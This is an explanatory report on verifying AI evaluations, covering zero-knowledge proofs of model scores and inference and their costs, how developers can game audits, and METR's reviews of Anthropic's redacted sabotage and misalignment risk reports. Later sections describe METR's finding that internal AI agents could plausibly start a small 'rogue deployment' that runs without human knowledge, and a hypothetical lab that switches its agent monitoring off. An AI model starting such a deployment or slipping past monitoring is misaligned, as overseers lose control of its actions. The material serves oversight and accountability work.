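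*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation scores for many kinds of model. It uses zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that a reader can check quickly and without contacting the prover.

### The statement that Alder proves

Alder publishes a commitment *C* to its weights. Brook's questions *x₁* to *xₙ*, the correct answers *y₁* to *yₙ* and the score *s* are also public. Alder keeps the weights *W* and the salt *r* secret, and proves that it knows a *W* and an *r* for which both of these hold:

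*C* = Commit(*W*; *r*)

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*, *W*) = *yᵢ*]

Here *f*(*xᵢ*, *W*) is the answer that a model with weights *W* gives to question *i*, and the square bracket equals 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. South and colleagues set *C* to an unsalted hash of the weights, as the Cambridge design does.

A toy model might have two secret weights, 3 and −2. Each question is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), and the model answers yes if 3*a* − 2*b* is above zero.

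| Question | 3*a* − 2*b* | Model's answer | Correct answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | No | No | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | No | Yes | 0 |

The score is 3/4, or 75%. A model with weights 3 and −1 would get all four right, but Alder can't claim that model's 100% because those weights don't match *C*. If Alder publishes the four answers as well as the score, a reader can work out that the first weight is positive and the second negative. The proof reveals nothing beyond the published results, but it can't hide what readers can infer from them.

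To make the proof, software breaks the calculation into elementary steps, such as 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 − 4 = −1, and writes each step as an equation called a constraint. It then encodes all the constraints in two polynomials that are identical only if every constraint holds. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the checker compares them at one random point from an enormous range, which almost certainly reveals any false step. Extra randomness in the proof stops the values at that point from revealing anything about the weights.

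### From a model to a published score

With the method of South and colleagues, Alder would proceed like this:

1. Alder saves its model in a common file format, and a toolkit called ezkl turns it into a circuit, which is a fixed list of constraints. The toolkit also produces a large proving key for Alder and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. Alder runs the test in the normal way and records each question and answer.
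3. For each question, Alder makes a proof from the weights and the proving key. The proof contains the model's answer and the hash of the weights.
4. Alder combines the proofs and publishes them with the verification key.
5. If a user later doubts an answer from Alder's product, Alder proves that the model with the same hash gives that answer to that prompt.

In the fourth step, Alder can bundle the proofs. Readers can then calculate the score themselves and look for other patterns, such as whether a face-recognition model with a good average does worse on some groups of people. But the bundle also exposes every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Alder can instead publish one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and give the stated score. This keeps the answers private, as Brook would want for hazardous questions, but readers see only the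 result that Alder chose to prove.

The fifth step lets Alder answer users immediately and provide proofs later, if anyone asks. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge answers at random or when something looks wrong, and that users who expose a substituted model get a reward. They acknowledge that a successful proof shows only that the committed model can give the answer, not that it did so at the time, so a different model that gave the same answer would go unnoticed. This gap matters little if the committed model keeps passing challenges on varied prompts.

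A bigger limitation for Brook is that whoever makes the proof needs every input to the calculation. Brook can hide its questions from the public by publishing a commitment in their place, but it has to show them to Alder, so it has to treat them as used up after one test. A zero-knowledge proof made by the developer can't hide each side's secrets from the other the way the enclave in the Gemini pilot did.

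### Costs in 2024

South and colleagues tried the method on models that were tiny even then:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
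| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of calculations than on the number of weights, so a proof for nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as one for the image generator, which has four times as many weights. Each proof for a language model covered only one token. If Brook's 1,000 questions each had a one-token answer, proving nanoGPT's answers on one machine would take 32 days. The size of the proving key was the tightest limit, because the key has to fit in the computer's memory.

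### Language models since then

Specialised systems soon handled larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested one of them, zkLLM from 2024, on a Llama model with seven billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the 183 KB proof took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) reports a proving time of 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model, and describes such proofs as impractical for commercial use.

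Other teams worked on small models and ordinary processors. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues presented a system that proves a run of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about 22 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested another system on several sizes of GPT-2 and found that increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. This is encouraging for tests with longer questions, although both lengths are very short.

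In April 2026 Bicakci considered proofs for models with tens of billions of weights to need too much computation to be practical. That was out of date by November, because Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, had released FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment can be used for about 16 million requests.

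If each of Brook's 1,000 questions filled a request of that size, one GPU could prove them all in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would total 18.8 GB, and a reader would need almost five hours to check them. The model is 1.6 million times as large as the nanoGPT that would have taken 32 days.

The overhead is still high. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. According to the same article, one rival, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. Another, the start-up Attestable, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results.

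*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-weight model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that rate, 1,000 questions would cost $64. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. He recommends the system for open models, whose weights are already public.

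It is hard to say how far these systems are from handling the best commercial models in terms of weights, because the developers don't publish the number. Text length is a clearer obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of English, and Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* cites TechCrunch as saying that neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to use FlashProve.

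### Proofs about a slightly different model

Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, where the order in which the chip adds numbers can change the result of a long sum. A proof needs one exact result, so FlashProve and Sable first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The proof covers the converted model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original.

Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from the ordinary model with its converted version, and no reply matched the converted model's first choice at every token. The converted model may still be nearly as capable, since Solberg found that two of his converted models scored at most 1.6 percentage points below the originals on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. But as with the compressed models in the Cambridge audits, even a small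 loss could put Alder's model on the wrong side of the danger mark.

Alder could avoid the discrepancy by selling the converted model. Solberg wrote software that runs such models, and it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed version when serving 32 requests at once. Few companies would accept slower and slightly less accurate answers for the sake of a proof that most customers will never check.

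*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to leave the commercial model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of its calculations, and the proof covers a random sample of them, allowing for rounding. But at the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that routes customers to a cheaper model, but not to certify a test score. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

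### Proofs that also cover the training data

Brook may also want to know whether its questions were in the training data, which Alder won't show to anyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for answering such questions. Alder first publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that training on exactly that data produced those weights. The random numbers used in training come from a public source, so Alder can't pick convenient ones. An auditor then sends a function *F*(data, weights), and Alder returns the result with a proof that it used the data and weights that match the published hashes.

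Brook's function could count how many of Brook's 1,000 questions appear in the data, and Brook would learn the count without seeing any of the data. The first proof is essential because without it, Alder could hash a cleaned copy instead of the data it actually trained on.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before Alder hashed it. It is also far from practical for a large language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that training is orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer, and that each step depends on the one before. Proving only the second part would take less computation, but Brook would then have to trust Alder about which data it used.

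### When the developer sees the test before committing

A proof of a score covers only one set of questions. If the developer knew those questions when it committed to the model, the score can be a poor measure of how the model does on others. In experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and get less than 30% right on new data of the same kind, even though every proof was valid and the committed model was the one in use.

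They identify several assumptions that fail when the developer is dishonest:

- The developer doesn't know the test data when it commits to the model. Knowing a small part of the data can be enough to cheat.
- A good result on the test data carries over to new data. The cryptography guarantees only the first result.
- Correct training implies a trustworthy model. The developer chooses the training data, so a proof that it followed the agreed procedure doesn't show that the data were suitable.
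- A statistical comparison of the training and test data would expose the manipulation. Common tests failed to do so.

Luck and colleagues examined whether nine published schemes are vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Three are, three more are if the auditor uses public test data, and three withstand it. They don't claim that the cryptography in any of the schemes is broken. Their main experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, on data such as census and credit records, with only preliminary tests on neural networks, so the results don't show how large the gap could be for a language model. SWE-bench Verified has already shown, however, that leaked questions can spoil a test without elaborate cheating.

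South and colleagues described part of this problem in 2024, warning that a developer could train a bad model specifically for a benchmark, prove its score, and then sell that same model.

The main repair is to change the order. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws new test data at random, and only after that does the developer make the proof. Luck and colleagues also calculate how much data this takes. Suppose the auditor wants the model's error rate to be at most *t* and passes any model whose measured rate is at most *t* + *δ*. With *n* random questions, a model with a true rate above *t* + 2*δ* will pass with a probability of at most:

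2 exp(−2*nδ*²)

The same limit applies to the probability of failing a model that meets the target. With 10,000 questions and a margin *δ* of 2 percentage points, this limit is about 0.0007. Halving the margin while keeping the same limit takes four times as many questions.

The formula also works for the share of dangerous questions that a model gets right. With 1,000 questions, Brook needs a margin of about 6.2 points to keep the probability of a mistake below 0.001. To be that sure the true score is no higher than 70.0%, Brook should pass the model only if it scores 63.8% or less. The reported score of 61.4% meets this stricter limit, but the margin is valid only if Brook drew the questions at random after Alder committed to the model.

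If Alder registers its commitment to a model in a transparency log, and a public source of random numbers later selects the questions from a large pool to which Brook has committed, outsiders can check that Alder's commitment came before the selection. The log also shows how many models Alder committed to before one passed.

Replacing the questions after every audit is expensive when experts write them by hand. An enclave would avoid this expense, but Alder should still commit to the model first in case some questions have leaked.

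For proofs of correct training, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person whose records are in the data sign their own, so that the developer can't invent or alter records. They leave an efficient version to future work.

### Trusting mathematics and software instead of hardware

A reader who accepts an attestation trusts the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine. Song adds that attestation ties the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. A zero-knowledge proof removes those dependencies. An attack like TEE.fail couldn't forge one, and anyone can check an old proof without needing to know whether a signing key had leaked before the proof was made.

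The proof system that South and colleagues used relies on random numbers from a public ceremony. Someone who knew all the secrets behind those numbers could forge proofs, but the system is secure as long as at least one participant destroyed their share. Sable and FlashProve are built on hashes and don't need a ceremony.

Software bugs are probably a greater risk than flaws in the mathematics. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used bugs in Google's code to prove a result it hadn't achieved. Anthropic has reduced this risk by having a computer check the mathematical argument behind FlashProve and by writing a second, slower verifier to compare with the fast one. But Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all describe the same system.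 Another open problem, mentioned by Infobae, is that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

As with the code in an enclave, someone also has to read the circuit and the scoring rule.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties won't trust hardware and want evidence they can check again later. It recommends enclaves where they do trust the hardware, and random checks for large volumes of data. Brook's test is an occasional audit, so a proof would suit it if the questions were disposable. An enclave is better for a secret test that Brook wants to use on ten developers.

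### Tests that a proof can't cover

Multiple-choice questions suit this method best, because each answer can be a single token that a fixed rule can grade. In the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model writes a short program and the grader runs it. To keep the program private, as South and colleagues explain, Alder would have to prove that the model produced all its tokens in the right order and that the program then ran correctly and gave the stated output.

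Scores on agent tasks are much harder to prove. An agent in a hacking exercise may run for hours, send commands to other computers and respond to what they return. Alder could prove that its model issued a certain command after receiving a certain reply, but not that the other computer sent that reply. Song says explicitly that his system does not prove that such outside information is true. Brook could run those computers itself and sign everything they return, but then readers would have to trust Brook. These tasks also involve far more text than the 1,024 tokens FlashProve can handle.

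When people grade the answers, they can sign their grades, and a proof can show that the published average follows from the signed grades. The proof can't show that a grader understood the answer. A second AI model could do the grading instead, but its computation would also have to be proved, and readers would still have to decide whether it grades well.

Some tests measure what people can do with a model's help, such as whether novices with access to it complete a laboratory task more often than novices without it. Alder could prove that every answer the participants received came from the committed model. The rest of the evidence has to come from observers in the laboratory, who record which participants succeeded, and from experts, who judge whether the task resembles the real danger.

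## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews of the full text

Some evidence about AI risk is too varied for a proof or an attestation to cover. In a risk report, a developer combines test results, staff surveys, security measures and past experience into an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone has to read that argument to judge it. Since October 2025 Anthropic has published several such reports with passages removed. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, has read fuller versions and published its opinion of them, including whether the removed passages mattered.

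### The pilot in October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. The report covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible, and published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

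METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared from 20 August onwards: redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Opus 4 stayed below one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic staff answered further questions in writing and in calls.

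METR doesn't say how many passages Anthropic withheld, but calls the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters the training data, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It marked each redaction where it occurs in the text. METR confirmed this publicly, which matters because readers of the public version can't detect an unmarked deletion.

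METR judged the redactions on four points:

- scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- justification: whether the stated reasons fit the removed text
- balance: whether Anthropic's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in seeing it
- materiality: whether anything removed bears on METR's disagreements with the report

The last point makes this a redaction statement. METR found the redactions fair on balance. It said the only ones that mattered to its assessment were an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added to the public version that it had shared this information with METR, so readers know what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

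METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought parts of the reasoning were overconfident. Its questions also improved the report. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised several passages. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the published version.

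### Five withheld passages

Anthropic (2026) published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the text it received that day. A second document with the same title covers a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, after seeing a draft of METR's criticisms. METR published both reviews on 12 March.

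This time the number of omissions is known. The public version leaves out five passages, and a footnote gives the reason for each. METR read all five. Anthropic withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR also saw a draft of another internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR checked the five labels against the hidden text and had small corrections that a reviewer without that text could not have made. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR wanted the public-safety label to mention operational security too. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. But overall, METR judged that releasing the passages would have harmed Anthropic and that the public would have learned little about the risk from them. It also said they had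 little influence on its conclusions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Much of the information that changed METR's mind was missing even from the unredacted report. For example, Anthropic said in private messages that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR disclosed this in its review and took it as slight evidence that other experiments might contain undetected errors. METR assessed the report's five redactions, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this kind of information in the report.

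### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

A reviewer that depends on a company for access has a reason to be lenient with it. METR's review of 8 May 2026 is the best available test of whether METR was lenient with Anthropic. It covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

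METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It had several objections to a survey of how people used the model:

- The sample was too small, and the answer options were too coarse.
- The framing of the questions could have affected the answers.
- METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

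METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research before they fully automate it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

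METR agreed with Anthropic about the model but criticized the report. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but would have left out most of the review. The review is good evidence that METR will publish criticism that embarrasses Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use, because that verdict would harm Anthropic far more than a complaint about a survey.

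METR had additional non-public material from Anthropic for this review and also used some from the previous review. METR doesn't say in its summary how many passages Anthropic withheld from the public or whether it considered the redactions fair. In the summary of the March review, METR said the review would discuss redactions, but this summary lists only a synopsis of Anthropic's case and an assessment of it.

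As in March, METR wrote a second review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make. In that version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still finds the support for the conclusion inadequate. METR advises the public to read the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

### Two reviews of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating of the danger posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed one section 67 days later and another 83 days later, so readers had no verdict from METR for the first 67 days.

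Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

METR's review of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went much deeper. It was part of a larger assessment for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low. But it thought these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. This goes further than the criticism in May because it concerns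 the models' capabilities as well as the quality of Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic also had rights over METR's own text, and these changed over time. METR describes them in four of its reviews:

| Review | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To check it before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes |
| March 2026 | To redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
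| 20 October 2026 | To redact it or veto publication | No redactions; METR made minor edits after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | To redact non-public information | METR describes any redactions that were important to its conclusions |

A veto is more dangerous to the public than a redaction. METR can announce that Anthropic removed a sentence, but if Anthropic blocks a whole review, the public may never learn that the review existed. In March METR reduced this danger by getting permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have asked what happened to it if Anthropic had blocked it.

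### An incident that the report left out

The August report includes a review by one of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the model called the report mostly candid but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed. It also objected that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

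Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, though that opinion comes from an AI model Anthropic developed and is hardly independent evidence. As with the runs that Brook left out, an incident that Anthropic never wrote up leaves no redaction for METR to review. Reviewers who had only the internal version, as in October, could not have noticed an incident missing from it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had revealed, but only on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

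### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, already included sections on redactions and outside review. The rules below come from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was in force when the August report came out.

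Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It may withhold text to meet legal obligations, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists. It aims, but is not required, to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be very general.

The policy also names who receives which version:

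| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and the internal feedback on it |
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted version |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic carries out a full review | Every section, though it may divide them among several reviewers |
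| The public | The redacted version |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose the company's directors. For a full review, Anthropic may withhold text from the reviewers only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive.

Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of comprehensive outside review, but it must get one only if the report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust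 can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

The first condition gives Anthropic a good deal of control, because even a report with half its pages redacted needs no outside review if Anthropic concludes that none of its models has crossed the threshold. METR's doubts in November about the early-warning threshold show that experts can disagree with Anthropic on such questions.

The Trust can request a review of the whole report or of particular sections, whether or not the two conditions hold, and the result may be public or private. Anthropic added this power on 29 April, in version 3.2 of the policy, along with the Trust's right to approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report by the time it came out. The policy gives no such right to regulators, customers or the public, but employees who have read the full version can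 complain if they think the public version omits too much.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. They need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose only income is contracts from AI companies wouldn't qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff.

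Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They have to judge the report's evidence and reasoning, and also its redactions, on the same four points METR used in the pilot. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The veto over the review of 20 October is hard to reconcile with that freedom. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic engaged them before it announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that they expect different terms in future. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because the contents can change at any time, the whole arrangement depends on trust. The policy does require Anthropic to publish each change by the day it takes effect,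 and to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures.

### Relying on the reviewer

The public can't check METR's claim that a withheld passage doesn't matter. It can only judge the claim by METR's record, especially the May review, and by METR's incentives. METR would risk its reputation if it vouched for a misleading redaction and the text later came out, but it might not be given the next report if it criticised every redaction.

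METR's access varied so much that readers can't learn much from its name on a review alone. In October 2026 it had one document. In the pilot it had much more, but it still couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of effective computing power. It tried to check some of Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR was free to contact them and other staff privately, but it had managed only one interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could have exposed a crude falsehood, but it is little evidence of whether the answers were complete.

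The August report covers three kinds of risk: misaligned models, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. METR's two reviews cover only the first two. Their findings don't apply to the weapons section, which requires different expertise, but a reader who hears that "METR reviewed the report" could easily assume they do.

A second reviewer with equal access would make the verdict less dependent on one organisation's mistakes or loyalties, but the full version could then leak from one more place. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

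### Reports that change after the review

In its reviews, METR identifies the report by title and date, but these don't show whether the text on Anthropic's website today is the text METR read.

In practice, a review can describe a text that isn't public yet, because Anthropic revises its reports in response to criticism. After Anthropic sent METR the March revision of the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. When METR published its two reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March text "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". It promised another review if any further changes affected its opinions. Until Anthropic updated the public version, readers had one public report and two reviews, one of which described the unpublished March text.

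Such revisions are mostly good, since they correct faults that the reviewer found. But readers depend on METR to compare every new version with the old one and notice if a qualification has disappeared. Even if somebody saved earlier copies, readers can compare only the public parts. They can't tell whether Anthropic has changed a withheld passage, or quietly moved a sentence from the public part into a redaction that METR has already approved.

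METR's own pages change too. In one copy of its May announcement, METR says it expects Anthropic to revise the public report. METR's copy at another address omits that paragraph from the main text and has a footnote mark that the first copy lacks. The difference is probably harmless, but a careful reader would want a permanent record of the reviews' wording as well.

### Putting the hash in the review

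Anthropic could close this gap with the method that Brook used for its ten parts. The five withheld passages of the Opus 4.6 report split the public text into at most six stretches, making up to eleven parts in total. Anthropic would compute a single value *R* from the salted hashes of these parts, sign it and register it in a transparency log.

METR would compute *R* from the full version and quote it in its review. A reader would compute it from the public text with its salts and the five commitments to the hidden passages, which total 160 bytes. If the two values match, the public words are the ones METR read, and the five gaps replace the same five passages METR read. The text needs salts because a withheld passage may contain little more than a number, such as an estimate of computing power, which a competitor could otherwise guess.

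A single hash of the complete file would be simpler, but the public couldn't compute it without the hidden passages. The 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive the full report could still use it to check that METR had reviewed the same text, and report any mismatch.

If each version had its own value, readers could tell that the February and March reviews covered different texts. Anthropic could keep the old salts for the parts it left alone, so that their commitments stayed the same and readers could see which parts had changed. But any edit, from a corrected comma to a reversed conclusion, would break the match with the old value. METR would then have to check each changed part and sign the new value, or readers would not have its endorsement of the final text.

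None of this would make METR more honest, give it better access, or change who chooses the reviewer. If Anthropic had left an incident out of the full version, the hash would still match that incomplete report. If METR had misjudged a redaction, only people allowed to read the redacted passage could use the hash to confirm exactly what METR had misjudged.

*R* also wouldn't cover the private answers that persuaded METR to drop some of its objections, because they aren't in the report. Anthropic and METR could both sign a salted commitment to the written answers and publish it with the review. If an answer later proved false, an investigator with access to the written answers and the salt could establish what Anthropic had told METR.

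## METR's reports on AI companies and the companies' right to redact them

METR also writes its own reports about AI companies. For these it needs information that only the companies have, and a company usually provides it on the condition that the company can redact some of it before publication. METR knows what was redacted because it wrote the original text, but it can tell readers that something important is missing only if its agreement with the company allows this.

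### Four companies in one report

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security measures.

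The work went through five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report covering all four.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information they offered, but it didn't ask for their approval.

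No company could block the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

A company could also ask METR to make a fact anonymous instead of removing it. This lets METR publish more, because a joint report can describe a weakness without naming the company. But METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn little from the report about which of the four is safest.

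### The redaction statement, phrase by phrase

Near the top of the report is a one-sentence redaction statement on whether anything removed mattered. Each phrase in it limits what METR is promising:

- "Except where explicitly noted in the report" means that METR may describe some important redactions in the text. Someone who reads only the statement can't tell whether there are any.
- "No additional redacted information" covers what the companies removed. It doesn't cover facts that they never gave METR.
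- "Important to our conclusions" makes METR the judge. A redaction that hides something embarrassing but irrelevant to rogue deployments would pass.
- "From any of the participating companies" covers all four at once, but not a company that joined and then left.

METR says it noted a redaction only if it judged, subjectively, that the redaction was "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk. This is a stricter test than "important". The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't flag these in the text.

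METR calls a statement "qualified" if it has to disclose an exception, much as an auditor's qualified opinion says that a company's accounts are fair except in some stated respect. METR's later report on an incident at OpenAI explains when this happens. If METR and the company agree on how to describe an important redaction, the description goes into the text and the statement remains unqualified. If they can't agree, the statement has to disclose that something important is missing. This gives the company a reason to accept an honest description, because otherwise there will be a warning on the first page.

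### Three hundred hidden lines, or one

Suppose Brook writes two reports on how well developers monitor their internal agents, one about Alder and one about its rival Dale. Alder blacks out 300 lines of server names and code. Dale blacks out one line: "Dale switched its monitoring off on 9 of the 30 days we examined." Brook concludes that Dale would probably miss a misbehaving agent.

Alder blacked out more lines than Dale, but the line count is a misleading measure of which company is more secretive. According to Brook's redaction statements, nothing Alder removed was important to the conclusions, whereas Dale removed something important. Only someone who has read the hidden lines can tell readers this.

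If Alder had blacked out 40 lines the year before instead of 300, and Brook had made the same statement both years, the count would show readers that they can now check less of the report for themselves and have to rely more on Brook. Anyone can confirm the count, even though nobody outside can verify Brook's statement. A high count might also lead a reader to ask whether Brook had judged the 300 lines together or only one at a time, because lines that are trivial separately can add up to something important.

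Readers of METR's May report cannot count the redactions, because METR marked only those it considered highly relevant and left out the other redacted details without marking them.

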